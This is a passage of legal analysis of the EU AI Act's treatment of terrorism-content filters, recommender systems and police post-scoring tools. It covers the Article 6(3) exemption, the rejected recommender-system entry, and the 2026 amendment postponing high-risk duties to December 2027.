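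Recital 41 of the 2021 proposal met part of the objection, since under it high-risk status does not make it lawful to use a system that other laws forbid. A platform with a certified filter would still have had to respect its users' rights and hear their appeals. The required tests would also have produced evidence that opponents of filtering currently have to obtain from leaks. The CE marking would be a weak defence if a platform's own records showed that a third of its flags in one language were wrong.

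The worry that filters will become compulsory is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what a future government might do. It is a good reason to keep the ban on requiring automated tools, and perhaps not to give filters an official mark of approval, but it doesn't justify leaving them untested.

### Parliament's proposal on recommender systems

Legislators came closest to regulating moderation as high-risk AI with a proposal on recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what users see in their feeds. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, attributes the idea to Green members of Parliament. Parliament's committees included it in the compromise text they approved on 11 May 2023 (Deloitte, *Internet Regulation Updater*, 2023). The proposal applied only to platforms above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45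 million monthly users.

Parliament's reasons, given in a new recital, were that platforms of this size can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections, and that meeting the AI law's requirements would help them with the risk assessments they already had to make under the Digital Services Act. Much the same reasoning could apply to their filters, which determine whether a post can appear in anyone's feed.

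The proposal might have covered some terrorism detectors. If a platform used a detector's score to push a doubtful post down users' feeds instead of deleting it, the detector would arguably have been part of a high-risk recommender system. The same detector used only to delete posts would have stayed off the high-risk list, so the more drastic measure would have been subject to lighter rules.

The entry is absent from the adopted Act, which does not explain the omission. Bertuzzi reports that the amendment was rejected, presumably in the later negotiations with the Council, since Parliament had voted for it in June 2023. The most plausible reason is overlap with the Digital Services Act. A later analysis from the Center for Democracy & Technology would support this explanation. In *Pt. 3 – Freedom of Expression*, Lazaro Cabrera (2024) concluded that high-risk status would not have added much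 for recommender systems. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their feeds, and the largest must offer a version that does not rely on profiling.

This argument is weaker for filters. Lazaro Cabrera was comparing how much transparency and choice the two laws give users, and no platform can offer users the choice of a feed with terrorist content in it. A filter mainly needs proper testing, and the Digital Services Act is less demanding about that. Parliament's entry also covered only the largest platforms, where the two laws overlap most. The rejection of that entry is therefore little evidence of whether a high-risk label would be useful for vendors and small hosts.

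One practical objection to listing the platforms' systems as high-risk has weakened since 2021, when a platform could reasonably complain that it would answer to one authority for its filter and another for its moderation. The 2026 amendment puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems embedded in the largest platforms, with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act as the starting point. If legislators listed these platforms' filters today, a single authority would already handle much of the supervision.

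Recommender systems may still be high-risk in some cases. Lazaro Cabrera considers it an open question whether the entry on influencing elections covers a system that suggests political content. Bertuzzi raises the possibility that the vague wording on access to self-employment covers platforms where people earn money from what they post. The same argument would be weak for a terrorism filter, because its purpose is to judge posts.

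### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Both Parliament and the Council thought the 2021 proposal went too far in treating every system with a listed use as high-risk. In December 2022, the Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, while Parliament's 2023 text would have classed listed systems as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. These proposals led to Article 6(3) of the adopted Act.

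Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Suppose the police collect 20,000 public posts while investigating an attack. To help officers select evidence for a prosecution, they use a tool that scores how likely each post is to be genuine terrorist content rather than a fake or a parody. Because the tool checks authenticity, it falls under the entry on evaluating evidence. The vendor claims the exemption, saying the tool merely sorts the posts. The examples in the table come from recital 53.

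| Condition | Example | Does the police tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories; finding duplicates | No: the score is a judgement about what a post is and how far to trust it |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Polishing the language of a finished document | No: the tool acts before an officer has assessed the post |
| Detecting patterns in earlier decisions | Checking whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading | No: it assesses new posts, not officers' past decisions |
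| Preparatory task | Indexing, searching or translating files | Doubtful: the score goes beyond preparation if it decides what officers read |

The recital seems to cover sorting like separating invoices from letters, where the category is obvious and has few consequences. This weakens the vendor's best argument, that sorting documents into categories is a procedural task, because deciding whether a post is a sincere threat or a joke requires assessing its meaning. If officers have time to read only the 500 highest-scoring posts, the other 19,500 will play no part in the case, including any that would have cleared a suspect. The tool therefore influences the outcome even though officers make every decision about the posts they read.

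A tool that only translated the posts, put them in chronological order, or removed exact duplicates would have a much better claim to the exemption.

If the tool also uses the authors' earlier posts to infer whether they sympathise with the attacker, it profiles them, and the vendor cannot rely on any of the four conditions. This holds even if the tool is accurate and its scores are only advisory.

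However, the rule on profiling does not add any uses to the list. Lazaro Cabrera describes it as covering any system that uses profiling in one of the Annex III areas, which is slightly too broad because Article 6(3) applies only to systems that already match a listed use. A police tool that scores posts without evaluating their authors or testing evidence probably matches none, so its vendor does not need an exemption. The same goes for a platform that profiles its users for its own purposes.

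The exemption in Article 6(3) would have mattered much more if legislators had listed platform filters as high-risk. A company could have argued that its hash matcher merely finds duplicates, or that its classifier only prepares a queue for moderators. The argument would fail for a tool that deletes posts automatically, because the tool determines the outcome, and it would be weak where hurried moderators usually accept the tool's suggestion. But providers make the first decision about whether the exemption applies, and many would probably have claimed it.

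A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration in the 2026 amendment. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, nine civil-society organisations welcomed the failure of that plan because it would have let companies avoid the high-risk duties almost without trace. They criticised the final compromise because providers now have to publish less. In particular, the public entry no longer includes a summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

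This change makes little difference to the public for police tools, because providers register law enforcement systems in a closed section of the database that only the authorities can read. A journalist could not have used the database, before or after the amendment, to find out that a vendor had declared its tool for scoring posts harmless.

### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said in its press release that the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

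The European Union gave its reasons for the postponement in the regulation's recitals. Technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were all late, and starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. Standards matter because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, the vendor of a police scoring tool would have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

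According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli thinks the debate has put too much blame on the standards, which are voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies. She considers the member states' delays more important because the law cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. In her view, the postponement partly rewarded governments for being late. But starting on time would probably have achieved little in a country with nobody to inspect a police force's software.

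Critics of the delay disagree about what the EU should have done instead. Raposo writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", because the Act's problems lie in its design rather than its timetable. She objects, for example, to standards meant for healthcare, policing and education together, because one that works in one field may be almost meaningless in another. That would be a serious problem for detectors, since a general accuracy standard could hardly specify how often a tool may mistake reporting for glorification. But she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and her examples do not include the contents of Annex III.

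Amnesty International, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the other organisations behind AlgorithmWatch's analysis want the existing safeguards to apply sooner. They point out that police forces and other authorities already use such systems, so delay leaves people unprotected. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found the same split over the EU's wider deregulation programme, which industry considered too slow and digital rights groups thought went too far.

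The amendment delayed the high-risk rules but did not change how the law classifies detectors. It left Annex III and the text of Article 6(3) unchanged, and revised the classification rules only for safety components. The delay does not affect the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, which has applied since February 2025.

For police tools, the delay may last much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only after a significant change to its design. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The postponement did not move that deadline, but it gave vendors 16 more months to put systems on the market and qualify for the extra time.

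The regulation also clarifies that this grace period covers a whole model of a system, including copies sold later. For example, a vendor that supplies an account-scoring tool to one police force in November 2027 could sell identical copies to other forces in 2029, and none of the copies would have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. A vendor that redesigned the tool to reduce its errors could lose the grace period, which gives it some reason to put off improvements.

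Article 4a of the amendment extends the permission to use sensitive personal data for bias checks from high-risk systems to all AI systems, under the same strict safeguards. The permission therefore covers platform filters, although they are not on the high-risk list. The article does not oblige any platform to carry out such checks. The civil-society groups worry that such exceptions will make it normal to use data about people's religion or politics in AI development.
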